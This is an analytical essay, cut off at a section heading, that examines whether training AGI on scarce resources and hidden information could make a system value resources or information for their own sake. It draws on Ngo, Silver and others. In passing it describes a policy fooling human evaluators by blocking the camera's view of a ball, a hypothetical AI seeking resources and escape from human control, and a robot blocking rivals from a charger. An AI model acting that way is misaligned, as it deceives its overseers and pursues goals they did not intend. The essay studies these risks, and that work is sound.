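# Real-world difficulties in AGI training environments and the learning of proxy goals

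## The claim and its steps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people can. Alignment theory studies whether such a system would pursue the goals its designers intended, and one argument in that field starts from the system's training environment. Anyone acting in the real world has incomplete information and limited time, energy and money. If only an environment with the same difficulties can produce general ability, then a system in training will regularly have to gather information or resources before it earns any reward. It may learn to pursue information or resources for their own sake, instead of what its designers rewarded.

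### Reward, goals and environments

Writers on this argument usually have reinforcement learning in mind, a way of training a system by trial and error with a numerical signal. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, describes the basic set-up. An agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and a number called the reward. The agent has to find out by acting what brings reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that behaviour that led to high reward becomes more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that takes what the agent has observed so far and returns its next action. The training environment is everything the system interacts with during training: tasks, observations, available actions, limits and the source of reward.

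Legg and Hutter define the agent's goal as getting as much reward as possible. The alignment argument requires dropping that definition. Ngo (2022), in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, distinguishes a policy's goals from the reward function that trained it. Reward shapes the policy, but the policy's goals depend on the internal representations it has learned. He defines these goals as the outcomes that the policy robustly represents as having high value. A policy can also do well without such goals, by following heuristics that map situations directly to actions without representing the outcome. In 2022, Ngo thought most existing policies probably worked mainly by heuristics, and he expected this to change as systems came to act coherently over longer periods.

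Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in a simulated town and rewards it for each parcel it delivers to the right door. Delivery is the intended goal, the one the designers want the reward to teach. The town contains real-world difficulties, which are features the robot must overcome to do well. Its battery drains, rival robots occupy the loading bays, and some addresses cannot be seen from the street. The hidden addresses are a case of imperfect information, in which the agent cannot observe everything relevant to choosing the best action. The robot is also a bounded agent, meaning that its experience, memory, computing power and depth of planning are limited. It therefore cannot work out from scratch at every corner what would best serve delivery.

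Recharging and reading the address board are useful subgoals because they help cause deliveries. Suppose that every correct door in the simulated town also happens to be green. Green doors are then an accidental correlate of reward, because they accompany it without helping to bring it about. Both useful subgoals and accidental correlates could become proxy goals. A proxy goal goes with reward in training but differs from the intended goal, so pursuing it can later fail to achieve the intended goal.

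A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. A robot that recharges so that it can make deliveries has delivery as its final goal. Another robot may recharge because it values a full battery, and in the simulated town the two may behave identically. Ngo revised the 2022 paper with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, and a note in the revised version suggests a way to tell the two robots apart. On a strict reading of the paper's definition, a network has a goal only if it pursues that goal even when doing so has no instrumental use.

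Information-seeking alone does not meet that standard. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes AIXI, an idealised agent that is uncertain about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI may explore in order to learn, but only because learning can increase its future reward. An observer who saw only this exploration could easily conclude that AIXI was curious.

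### The five steps

No single published work appears to set out the whole argument. The steps below are a reconstruction from several works, most by Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

1. General ability requires training in a complex environment.
2. An environment complex enough for that contains real-world difficulties, such as imperfect information and limited resources.
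3. Overcoming those difficulties predicts reward: the agent tends to earn more in the episodes where it finds the information or secures the resources.
4. Training can turn overcoming a difficulty into a final goal, so that the agent values the information or the resources themselves.
5. After training, that goal can diverge from the intended one, in situations where more information or more resources no longer serve what the designers wanted.

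A reader can accept any step and reject the next. Someone may agree that general ability requires complexity but think that a vast library of text is complex enough, and that a system trained on it never runs short of anything. Another reader may accept that batteries drain in the simulated town but point out that there is a charger on every corner. If the robot always has a full battery, recharging doesn't help predict which episodes go well. A reader may also agree that recharging predicts reward but expect training to produce a robot that recharges only as a means to other goals, since such a robot gets just as much reward. Even a robot that values a full battery for its own sake may never act on that value in a way that matters, if it is used in conditions like those of the simulated town or if its other goals restrain it.

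For this reason, the word "must" in strong versions of the argument might fit the claims about environments, but it does not fit the claims about what training does to goals, which are only about what can happen. If a reader gives each of the five steps a probability of 0.8, assuming the ones before it hold, the probability that all five hold is about 0.33. That figure is only an illustration, and it covers only this route, since a system could pick up a proxy goal in other ways even if one of the steps fails.

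### Ngo's version of 2020

The closest published statement, in Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), covers the middle of the chain. Ngo supposed that designers had already specified a safe objective and asked how an agent could still end up with different goals. He thought this likely when the training environment contains subgoals that consistently help agents score well, such as gathering resources or information. If agents reliably earn more reward after reaching such a subgoal, the training algorithm might select for agents that care about the subgoal for its own sake. He offered human evolution as an analogy.

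The passage claims that useful subgoals predict reward and that training can make them final goals, and it gives later divergence as the reason to worry. It does not argue that the environment has to contain such subgoals. Elsewhere in the report, Ngo gives reasons for thinking that open-ended environments favour general intelligence and long-term planning, but he treats training in them as one possible route to AGI and says that nobody yet knows which kind of training will work best. So the first of the five steps makes a stronger claim than he does. He uses "likely" for the misalignment and "might" for the mechanism.

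He also distinguished his claim from the better-known thesis of instrumental convergence, which is that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and continued operation. *The technical alignment problem*, part of Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AGI, illustrates this thesis with an AI that wants to invent a better solar cell and therefore also wants to gain resources and influence and to escape human control. The AI in this example needs a goal and enough foresight to see what would help, but it doesn't need to have practised any of these things.

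Ngo claims that reaching certain subgoals earns reward on the particular tasks people use to train a system, whereas instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means will help a deployed system achieve whatever goals it has by then. A means can be convergent in deployment without playing any part in training. For example, an agent with almost any ambitious goal could use self-improvement, but Ngo did not expect most training environments to support it, and an agent cannot earn reward for something it has no chance to do. The five-step argument therefore gives no reason to expect a final goal of self-improvement, although an agent that plans well might still choose it as a means.

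The two claims also predict different behaviour. If the delivery robot recharges only because a charged battery helps it deliver, it will stop recharging when there are no parcels left. If training has made a full battery one of its final goals, it will keep recharging, and may keep a rival away from the charger to do so. In practice the two causes will often be hard to tell apart, because they tend to favour the same goals. The revised version of the 2022 paper says they overlap because goals that contribute to reward on many training tasks will probably be useful in deployment for roughly the same reasons.

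Ngo returned to training pressures in a 2022 interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He did not lay out the five steps there, but some of his remarks bear on them. He said, for example, that a highly competent system must have faced some pressure in training towards achieving things over long periods, and that he had seen no account of how to apply such pressure without making the agent care about long periods. This resembles the step from useful subgoal to final goal, with time horizons in place of information and resources. It is more a challenge to other researchers than a demonstration, since the lack of a known way to apply the pressure without that effect does not show that none exists.

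His other remark suggests the opposite. Breeders have long practised artificial selection on dogs, which in some abstract sense gives dogs an incentive to take over the world, but dogs' motivations have not moved in that direction. The behaviour that would score highest in principle is a poor guide to what a learner comes to want, and the argument about training environments has to rest on what agents actually did there and what reward they received for it.

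### A right reward and a wrong one

The delivery robot's reward is correct because it is given only for parcels delivered to the right door, and any desire for full batteries develops despite this. A different failure occurs when the reward reinforces the wrong behavior. Ngo recounts an experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues in which people meant to reward a policy for grasping a ball with a claw. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, and the evaluators rewarded it. The feedback was at fault here, since the policy pursued exactly what was rewarded.

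*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, made the question of how a learned objective may differ from the training objective a separate subject, called inner alignment. Outer alignment means getting the reward right. Byrnes notes in the post that the literature also calls outer failures specification gaming and inner failures goal misgeneralization. In goal misgeneralization, a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. For example, a robot in an unfamiliar town might navigate expertly from charger to charger without delivering its parcels. A robot that drives into walls there doesn't meet the definition, because it has failed to learn enough to be competent.

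The two failures are harder to tell apart when designers add rewards for intermediate steps. If the company gives the robot a small reward for every recharge, the reward itself teaches it to value recharging, and the case no longer fits cleanly into either category. The same applies to gathering information, since researchers sometimes reward an agent directly for curiosity, or for empowerment, which is roughly its ability to influence what happens next. Ngo mentions this practice and finds it plausible that policies would learn to value curiosity and empowerment even without direct rewards, if the two were correlated with other rewards. Only the case without direct rewards tests the five-step argument. In the interview with Filan, Ngo said that he was moving away from a clean division between outer and inner problems. He proposed a spectrum, from systems guided entirely by their reward function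 to policies that make no reference to it, and he expected real systems to fall somewhere between.

### Useful subgoals and accidental correlates

In the simulated town, green doors and full batteries are both correlated with reward, so a theory based only on correlation will treat them alike. The revised version of the 2022 paper comes close to doing so. Its main predictive rule is that, other things equal, policies are more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. It puts the acquisition of resources under "spurious correlations between rewards and environmental features", together with small experiments in which an agent latched on to an incidental feature of its surroundings. The original 2022 version had a separate category for goals that are correlated with reward because they are useful in a wide range of environments, such as curiosity, empowerment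 and making money. It added that designers would want a system to pursue these goals only as steps towards something else.

The earlier sorting suits the present argument better because the two kinds of correlation respond differently to changes in training. Designers can break the link between green doors and reward by repainting the town. Training in a hundred simulated towns with doors of every colour would also break it, even if nobody had noticed the problem, but the link between energy and delivery would remain because the robot needs energy in every town. According to the revised paper, training on a wider range of tasks would remove many spurious correlations, but some might remain, and it gives resources as an example. A richer environment could thus protect against accidental correlates while reinforcing useful subgoals. The link doesn't have to be perfect either. According to a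 note in the revised paper, a policy might learn the goal most consistently correlated with reward, along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where the correlation is absent.

However, a robot that cares only about deliveries also has good reason to recharge, because recharging helps it make them, so its behaviour needs no further explanation. Ngo's example of broadly useful goals has the same difficulty. Agents that DeepMind trained across a large range of simulated games learned to experiment, use simple tools and switch to easier targets where they could. Ngo describes these behaviours as heuristics. They show that training on many tasks spreads useful behaviour widely, but not whether any of it had become a goal, let alone a final one.

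## Whether general ability requires training on real-world difficulties

The first two steps of the argument together imply that any AGI must have trained on real-world difficulties. How plausible this is depends on what "must" means.

On a logical reading, a general system that never trained on real-world difficulties is impossible. On a practical reading, such a system could exist, but no current or likely future training method would produce it. On a commercial reading, developers could leave the difficulties out of training but probably won't, because they want systems that work in the real world.

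Training on real-world difficulties is not logically necessary for general ability. A trained policy consists of numbers stored in a computer, and some other process, even a very lucky random number generator, could in principle produce the same numbers. A delivery robot with those numbers would respond correctly to a draining battery even if its battery had never drained before.

An AGI can by definition cope with hidden facts and shortages, since many of the tasks people do involve them. But this doesn't imply that it practised coping with them in training. People sometimes handle a difficulty well the first time they meet it because they have read about it or thought it through. Whether AI systems can do the same depends on how training works, so the claim that they need such practice should be tested.

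The later steps of the argument require that, when a system is trained on a difficulty, its own actions affect whether it overcomes the difficulty and its reward depends on the outcome. A robot that only watches films of other robots recharging doesn't meet this condition.

### One reward, many abilities

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make an ambitious case for rich environments. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, plan where to bury the next ones and bluff so that other squirrels don't steal them. Even a trivial reward could produce a wide range of abilities. An agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects would do better if it understood tides, persuaded people to help and eventually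 built a pebble-collecting corporation.

In this account, an environment "demands" an ability if an agent that lacks it will get less reward. Real-world difficulties create many of these demands. An early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and nobody could start with all the knowledge needed for every possible life, so the agent has to learn. Gathering information also takes energy and time, as when an animal turns its head to check for predators. The agent is also bounded, so it needs time to work out whether to run from a lion, and the lion gets closer while it thinks.

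Their main example of success is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go. Its only reward came at the end of each game, plus one for a win or minus one for a loss. From this signal alone it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. However, both players in Go can see the whole board, and neither has to gather scarce resources. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that one reward can produce many abilities, though all of them were abilities at Go. It is no evidence that hidden information or scarce resources are needed.

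TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objected that the thesis was too vague to mean much, and that its defenders offered no specific evidence beyond observing that known solutions are consistent with it. The squirrel example is open to this objection, because almost any useful squirrel behavior can be described as serving hunger. Silver and colleagues separate their hypothesis from the conjecture that powerful learning agents in complex environments will become generally intelligent in practice. They do not guarantee how fast such agents would learn, and they accept that one can build environments in which learning fails.

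The argument about proxy goals also needs reward in a rich environment to be necessary for general intelligence. The paper's title claims only that reward is enough, and other routes may be enough too. The paper comes closer to claiming necessity when it warns that simplified settings may avoid "difficulties that must inevitably be faced by any broadly capable intelligence". It also argues against particular alternatives, saying that learning to predict observations gives an agent no principle for choosing actions, and that learning from a fixed set of records works only for problems the records already largely solve. For example, a large collection of data on squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester.

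These arguments support the practical reading, but they apply to fewer systems than they seem to. The paper allows that one might imagine all the abilities of human intelligence emerging from enough human data. It denies that such data could be enough for a system that pursues non-human goals in non-human environments or finds solutions no person has found. An AGI only has to match people at human tasks, which is less demanding.

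### Easy paths and hard paths

Silver and colleagues think that some form of intelligence will emerge in a rich environment, whatever its details. Ngo was less sure, and in 2020 he contrasted two hypotheses about AGI training environments. The easy paths hypothesis is that training in many environments would produce general intelligence. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among complicated ones made up of many separate tasks, and that most training would produce only narrow skills.

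The word "paths" comes from a common picture of training as movement through a landscape. Each point is a possible setting of a network's parameters, and its height is the error the network makes with that setting. Training moves downhill in small steps. Generally intelligent networks might sit at the lowest points and still be hard to reach, because the slopes lead first into valleys where networks have only specialised skills. So the hard paths hypothesis can be true even if a general intelligence would outperform everything else in most environments.

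Ngo's main evidence was the history of AI. Researchers had expected chess, Go and the computer game StarCraft to require general intelligence, but the systems built to play them could do little else. One critic replied that environments were not holding the field back. Nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator, and researchers still had plenty of games that their systems could not master. Ngo answered that this left open whether better environments would speed up progress towards AGI.

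Ngo thought that the rise of human intelligence in an environment nobody designed is very weak evidence against the hard paths hypothesis, because of an anthropic selection effect, a bias that arises when only certain outcomes leave anyone around to observe them. Any being that can wonder how general intelligence arose must live somewhere it did arise, whether that happens on half of all inhabited planets or on one in a billion. Our existence therefore shows that at least one environment can produce general intelligence, but not how common such environments are.

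Other animals are fairly intelligent too, but this may not show that human intelligence was more than a fluke, because they share much of their ancestry with us. If some ancient trait such as sexual selection was essential and arose by luck, they would have inherited it as well. Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which each animal species has as many neurons as humans, without any added weight or energy use, and then evolves for a hundred million years with its body fixed. He expected that most species would develop new narrow skills but never reach advanced mathematics, perhaps because they live alone or have no limbs suited to using tools. His prediction is an intuition, and nobody can run the experiment to check it.

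Even if the hard paths hypothesis is right, it doesn't identify the features an environment needs. Ngo's list of candidates from human prehistory includes large groups, cooked meat, coordination in hunting, long childhoods, teaching, dexterous fingers and vocal ability. Many of these concern social life or the body. The ancestors of almost every animal faced scarce food and hidden predators, and nearly all of those lineages stayed narrow in their abilities, so these difficulties were not sufficient. It is harder to say whether they were necessary, since there is no comparison group of animals that evolved with plentiful food and could see everything.

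He also suggested that the limited storage capacity of DNA might have pushed animals away from narrow solutions, much as engineers limit a network to stop it from memorising its training data. This resource limit would have mattered for general intelligence, but no animal could have relieved it through its own actions. Since a learner can't gather more of such a resource, the limit creates no useful subgoal that might become a proxy goal.

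### What text prediction can and cannot do

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was early evidence against the hard paths hypothesis. It was trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. It could do many tasks it had not been separately trained for, although it had never had to find food, money or a place to recharge.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, had expected AGI later than many of his colleagues did, and the hard paths hypothesis was one of his main reasons. In response to Ngo's post, he explained that GPT-3's generality had moved him towards thinking that the environment would not be too hard to design, so he now expected AGI sooner than before. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

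Ngo still considered it plausible that training on language alone would level off before it produced good reasoning. He compared GPT-3's success at language to a chess computer's success at chess, though he thought the comparison was much weaker evidence in GPT-3's case. Another participant attributed GPT-3's failings to its architecture and expected that a better one trained on the same text could become an AGI. Shah doubted this but did not rule out that more scale would produce reasoning.

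Language models have since become much better at reasoning, but this does not settle the disagreement, because developers also changed the training. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of environments for training and testing language-model agents, describes a shift from imitating recorded examples towards reinforcement learning. It names the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as a system that benefited. Today's strongest systems therefore combine a long stage of text prediction with a later stage of trial and error. GPT-3 remains a counterexample to the claim that *broad* ability requires facing scarcity, but not to the claim that human-level ability does, since it had not reached that level.

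A defender of the argument might say that text prediction does involve real-world difficulties. The people who wrote the text had limited time and money, and they often wrote about those limits. The model also has imperfect information, because it cannot see the next word or what the writer was thinking.

But the model cannot do anything about its ignorance during text pretraining. It cannot ask the writer a question, look up a fact or wait for more evidence. Li and colleagues call such training "open-loop" because the model's outputs have no effect on what comes next. A model that reads the diaries of a thousand couriers may learn a great deal about flat batteries, and could perhaps give good advice about them. But it has earned better scores by predicting that a courier will recharge, never by recharging, and learning to predict an action is different from learning to take it. Text prediction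 may give a system some of the desires of the people it imitates, but that would be a separate route to a wrong goal, one that doesn't depend on the system overcoming difficulties itself.

Li and colleagues think that models can learn things from interaction that they cannot learn from records. An agent that acts sees the results of its own mistakes and learns to recover from them, whereas a model trained on fixed answers can let small errors pile up. Li and colleagues describe this feedback as a prerequisite for long-term stability and self-improvement in complex reasoning. Their reasoning is sensible and fits what developers now do. But showing that no amount of text could have the same effect would require comparing systems that differ only in interaction.

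### A theorem about general agents

Formal theory is another way to test whether general ability requires training on real-world difficulties. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a general agent as one that can achieve many different goals in an environment, and proves that any such agent has learned how its environment works. If the definition or proof relied on hidden information or scarce resources, that would support the idea that generality requires them.

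The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent can choose between at least two actions. Each action has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. The agent gets a goal instead of a reward. The goal might be to reach a certain state next, to reach it eventually, or to complete a sequence of such subgoals in order. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal, written $n$, is the largest number of subgoals in any one sequence. The agent has a failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any policy could have.

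The theorem shows how to work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a delivery robot gets up a slippery ramp on 35% of its attempts. It can press button A and then aim for at most $k$ successes in its next 20 attempts, or press button B and aim for more than $k$. A perfect agent picks whichever is more likely, so it presses B for every $k$ up to 6 and A from 7 upwards. The switch happens at 7 out of 20, which is 35%, so an observer can learn what the robot knows about the ramp without looking inside its network.

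More generally, let $p$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state, and let $\hat{p}$ be the estimate from the agent's choices. The theorem limits the error as follows:

$$|\hat{p}-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

For a perfect agent ($\delta=0$) and a true probability of one half, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and at most 0.05 at depth 201. An agent that can manage longer sequences must have more accurate knowledge of the environment.

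The theorem does not depend on hidden information or lasting scarcity. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent observes the whole state of the environment, which they list as a limitation of the proof. They also assume that every state can be reached from every other, so no supply can run out for good, and a goal to reach a state "eventually" has no deadline. The only difficulty they include is that goals take multiple steps. The theorem gives no useful bound for single-step goals, and a second theorem shows that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its action need not have learned how its environment works.

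Generality over goals therefore doesn't formally depend on imperfect information. The paper's experiment illustrates this on a small scale. Its agents learned from records of random movement through a world with 20 states and five actions. Agents with longer records could handle longer goals, although every agent still failed completely at some goals. None of them had to gather a resource or uncover a hidden fact to learn what they did.

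The paper also suggests that its result could replace some theories of how advanced thinking evolved, including those based on uncertain resources or complex social life. It argues that simple navigation tasks would have been enough if an animal had to succeed without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure meant death. But a shortage of second chances is itself a severe real-world difficulty, so the suggestion casts more doubt on the need for any particular difficulty than on the need for difficulty in general.

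The definition also requires much less than the ability to do a wide range of human jobs, since an agent can meet it by achieving many goals in one small, fully visible world. The theorem describes what a general agent must know, however it was trained, but not how to produce one. Richens and colleagues add that in domains too complex to model in advance, an agent will have to keep learning by interacting with the world. This gives some support to the practical reading, though an agent might do that learning on the job rather than in training.

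*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state and that choose partly at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. Even if every state looks identical to such an agent, its choices still reveal the probabilities of its environment.

This is because the goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually pass through every state, so for the goals in the proof, it needs knowledge only to make its first choice, between two options. It can even achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. In this setting, hidden information doesn't hinder the agent unless time is also limited. A delivery robot with an endless battery and no deadline could find a hidden address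 by wandering until it reached the right door, so it would have no reason to learn to read the address board.

### The difficulties that language-model agents now face

Developers may need to include real-world difficulties to achieve their own aims, even if general ability doesn't require them in theory. Language-model agents are systems that use a language model to choose actions such as clicking on a link, running a program or searching a database. Li and colleagues define the environments for such agents as partially observable, and most of the environments they list fit that definition, including every one in their table of computer-interface and research tasks. In WebArena, for example, an agent works on functioning websites but sees only the open tab or part of a page, and has to remember what it found elsewhere.

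Web tasks involve hidden information because browsers show one page at a time, not because developers wanted to make the tasks harder. A developer who wants an agent that can use the web will therefore train or test it with hidden information. Where the task allows it, developers also build environments with nothing hidden. The survey lists several puzzle games and two collections of tool-use tasks, API-Bank and ToolBench, as completely observable. Many of the listed environments are mainly tests, so they are better evidence of what developers want agents to do than of how any particular agent was trained.

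Limited memory is harder to avoid. A language model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and a long task can produce more than that. *ECHO* (2026) notes that useful observations may be spread over many tool calls and no longer fit. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the agent itself decides what to keep. When its history approaches the limit, it writes a summary and continues from that summary and, by default, its last two steps. If the summary leaves out a file path or an error message, the agent may fail later even if it is otherwise good at the task.

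This limit is a real-world difficulty in the full sense, since the agent's own actions determine whether it keeps the information it needs. Developers can make the difficulty milder, but they cannot remove the limit entirely. *FOCUS* (2026) also trains agents with a finite context window, but its software stores the state of the task and the agent's working files separately, so they remain available when the context changes. A bigger window would also help, but *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) identifies long contexts as a bottleneck in training.

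In long tasks, the agent also may not learn whether it has succeeded until the end. The same paper describes customer-service environments in which an agent talks to simulated users, looks up and changes records, and follows company policy, but receives a signal of success only after many steps. The work itself requires many steps, but it does not require withholding feedback for that long. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) proposes enriching the feedback agents receive from their environment so that they can get started on long tasks. Developers can also adjust the tasks. Li and colleagues describe environments that become harder as the agent improves, so that it rarely faces problems far beyond its ability.

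Some environments have scarcity only because their designers chose to add it. *Lomekwi* (2026) puts language-model agents in a sealed vault with several locked doors and tells them to open all the doors in as few actions as possible. Examining an object, combining two objects or trying one on a door uses one unit of a budget, while picking things up uses none. The designers could remove the budget without changing how the locks work. A budget like this is useful for studying how agents behave when actions are limited, but it gives no reason to think that agents need such limits to become capable.

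Other real-world difficulties are mostly missing from training environments. A simulated office has hidden files and long tasks, but the agent in it doesn't have to earn money to keep running. Li and colleagues find that most existing frameworks involve a single agent, so competition with other agents for the same resources is uncommon. They also explain that developers often use simulations because training in the real world is expensive, can be dangerous, and may expose private data.

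### Which "must" survives

The practical reading holds only for a narrow set of difficulties. Every system that people can build has finite memory and computing power, and an agent that works on long tasks will reach those limits in training. The case is weaker for hidden information, because text prediction produced broad ability without giving a model any chance to seek information. It is weaker still for scarce money, scarce energy and rival agents. The evidence from present systems is inconclusive, because the most capable ones were trained with both text prediction and reinforcement learning, and nobody has separated the contributions of the two at that level of ability.

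The commercial reading is much better supported. Developers want agents that can use websites, repair software and deal with customers, and they train agents on long tasks of this sort with hidden facts. The first step of the argument should therefore become a prediction that developers will probably train general agents on some real-world difficulties, whether or not general ability requires it.

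The later steps can start from this weaker claim, because a difficulty can affect what an agent learns to want even if the agent could have become capable without it. But under the weaker claim, developers can do more about the difficulty. If general ability depended on scarcity, they could not remove the scarcity without giving up the ability. As things stand, they can raise a tool budget, store an agent's files outside its context or give feedback earlier, and still train a useful agent. They have less freedom with hidden information, since an agent that always sees the whole website has not practised the job its users want done.

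## Why overcoming a difficulty goes with higher reward

The third step of the argument is that an agent tends to earn more reward when it finds the information it lacks or secures the resources it needs. Whether this holds in a training environment depends on how often the agent lacks these things, how much effort it takes to get them, and how much reward it loses by going without them. Two small examples show how these factors combine.

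### Two doors

A prize that gives a reward of 1 is behind one of two closed doors, and each door is equally likely. The agent can guess, or it can first look behind the doors, which subtracts 0.1 from its reward. Guessing gets 0.5 on average. Looking always reveals the prize, so an agent that looks first gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

If the doors are made of glass, the agent can see the prize from where it stands, so it earns 1 if it skips the step of looking and 0.9 if it doesn't.

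Suppose that a share $p$ of the training episodes have closed doors and the rest have glass ones. An agent that always looks earns 0.9 every time. An agent that never looks earns 0.5 when the doors are closed and 1 when they are glass, which averages $1-0.5p$. Always looking therefore beats never looking by

$$0.9-(1-0.5p)=0.5p-0.1$$

This is positive when $p$ exceeds 0.2, so always looking can increase the average reward even if most looks are useless. For example, when doors are closed in 30% of episodes, always looking earns 0.9 on average and never looking earns 0.85, although 70% of the looks reveal nothing new.

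An agent that looks only when the doors are closed does better than either. It earns $1-0.1p$, or 0.97 in the same mixture. But across this agent's episodes, looking is correlated with *lower* reward, because it earns 0.9 when it looks and 1 when it doesn't. Looking still helps, since the agent looks only in the hard episodes, where it would otherwise have earned 0.5. The third step is therefore true only if it compares looking with not looking in the same situation.

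The value of a look also depends on what the agent already believes. If it is 95% sure of one door, guessing earns 0.95 on average, which is more than it would earn by looking first. An unclear look is also worth less. If the agent sees only a blurred shape that points to the right door 60% of the time, looking earns 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 on average, the same as guessing when both doors are equally likely.

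### A flat battery

The same arithmetic applies to resources. Suppose that the prize is worth 1, reaching it takes 3 units of charge, and the agent starts with 2. Without a detour to the charger, the agent earns nothing. The detour reduces the reward by 0.1, so an agent that makes it earns 0.9. If the agent starts with 3 units, it can earn the full 1 without the detour.

When a share $q$ of episodes start with too little charge, always recharging earns $q-0.1$ more reward on average than never recharging, so it is better when $q$ exceeds 0.1. This threshold is half as high as in the door example because an agent without enough charge always loses the whole prize, while an agent that guesses loses it only half the time. In general, always overcoming a difficulty earns more than ignoring it when the share of episodes with the difficulty exceeds the reward given up to overcome it divided by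 the reward lost by ignoring it when it is present.

A fourth unit of charge adds no reward in this example, so reward goes with having enough charge rather than as much as possible. Extra charge does help if the agent cannot tell in advance how much it will need. Suppose half the prizes take 3 units to reach and half take 5, and one detour is enough to fill the battery to any level. Stopping at 3 units then earns 0.4 on average, and filling up to 5 earns 0.9. When charge is scarce and the agent doesn't know how much it will need, it has a reason to stock up, even though it will often end the episode with charge left over.

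### Free information and extra options

The door example is a case of a general result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Let $u(a)$ be the reward from an action $a$, which depends on facts the agent doesn't know, and let $x$ be something the agent could learn before acting. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid x]\Big]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

The left side is the expected reward of an agent that learns $x$ before choosing, and the right side is the best expected reward without that information. The left side can't be smaller, because the informed agent could ignore $x$ and act as it would have without it. It is larger whenever the agent might learn something that makes a different action better. With two closed doors, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5, so the agent should look first if doing so reduces its reward by less than 0.5.

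In the early 1950s, David Blackwell proved that if adding noise to the output of one information source can reproduce the output of another, every ideal agent does at least as well with the first source, whatever the agent's reward. He also proved the converse, that if every such agent does at least as well with one source as with another, adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Better information is therefore useful across tasks, which matters for systems trained on many of them.

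Good's result is that free information never lowers the expected reward of a single ideal reasoner, meaning an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. The result also assumes that learning the information changes nothing else, so the agent has the same actions and rewards as before, and nobody reacts to what it now knows.

Likewise, an extra option cannot lower the best reward an agent can get if the agent can ignore the option without penalty. A robot with 3 units of charge can do everything it could do with 2, and it can also reach the prize.

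### When knowing or having more does not pay

Getting information or resources usually takes time or effort, so they can be useful to have without being worth getting. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Similarly, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail by its own standards if it stopped to gather resources.

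Extra options can also have drawbacks. Gallow notes that more options take longer to consider, and that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition. A bounded agent may also be unable to find all the options it has in principle. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes a choice between two places where an agent has an astronomically large number of actions. In the first place, half the actions lead to one destination and half to another. In the second, one action leads to the first destination, another leads to the second, and all the rest lead to a third. An ideal agent has more options in the second place, but an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly find only one destination there, so in practice the first place gives it more choice.

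Information can also do harm when other agents respond to it, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in 1971. Suppose hail will destroy one of two farmers' crops, and neither knows whose. Both would rather have half a crop for certain than gamble on all or nothing, so they agree to share whatever survives. If they learn from a forecast whose field the hail will hit before they make the agreement, the lucky farmer has no reason to agree, and both lose their insurance. Even if only one farmer has seen the forecast, the other may refuse to deal with him once she knows he has seen it.

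Gallow gives a stranger case, in which Sia, an agent that wants only paperclips, gives up some of them to avoid learning something. Yesterday a perfectly accurate predictor gave her 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would later hand over 1, and nothing otherwise. She can now give up 90 paperclips to avoid finding out what it predicted. If she finds out, she will see no point in handing over a paperclip, and the predictor will have foreseen this, so she ends up with nothing. If she doesn't find out, she will hand over the paperclip because she regards doing so as good evidence that she has the 100, and she ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9.

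Sia pays because she expects her later self to abandon the best plan. If she could commit to handing over the paperclip whatever she learned, she would keep the 90 and end up with 99. The case violates Good's assumptions because the predictor's gift depends on how she will act on what she learns.

Cases like these are probably uncommon in current training environments, since most of the frameworks that Li and colleagues surveyed involve a single agent. Developers can create another exception by penalising the use of a resource or a source of information. In the door example, an extra penalty of more than 0.4 per look would make guessing the better choice. But the agent's average reward when the doors are closed would then fall from 0.9 to 0.5, so the penalty would remove the habit by making the agent worse at its task. Penalising only looks at glass doors would avoid this loss, but the developer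 would have to know which looks are unnecessary.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

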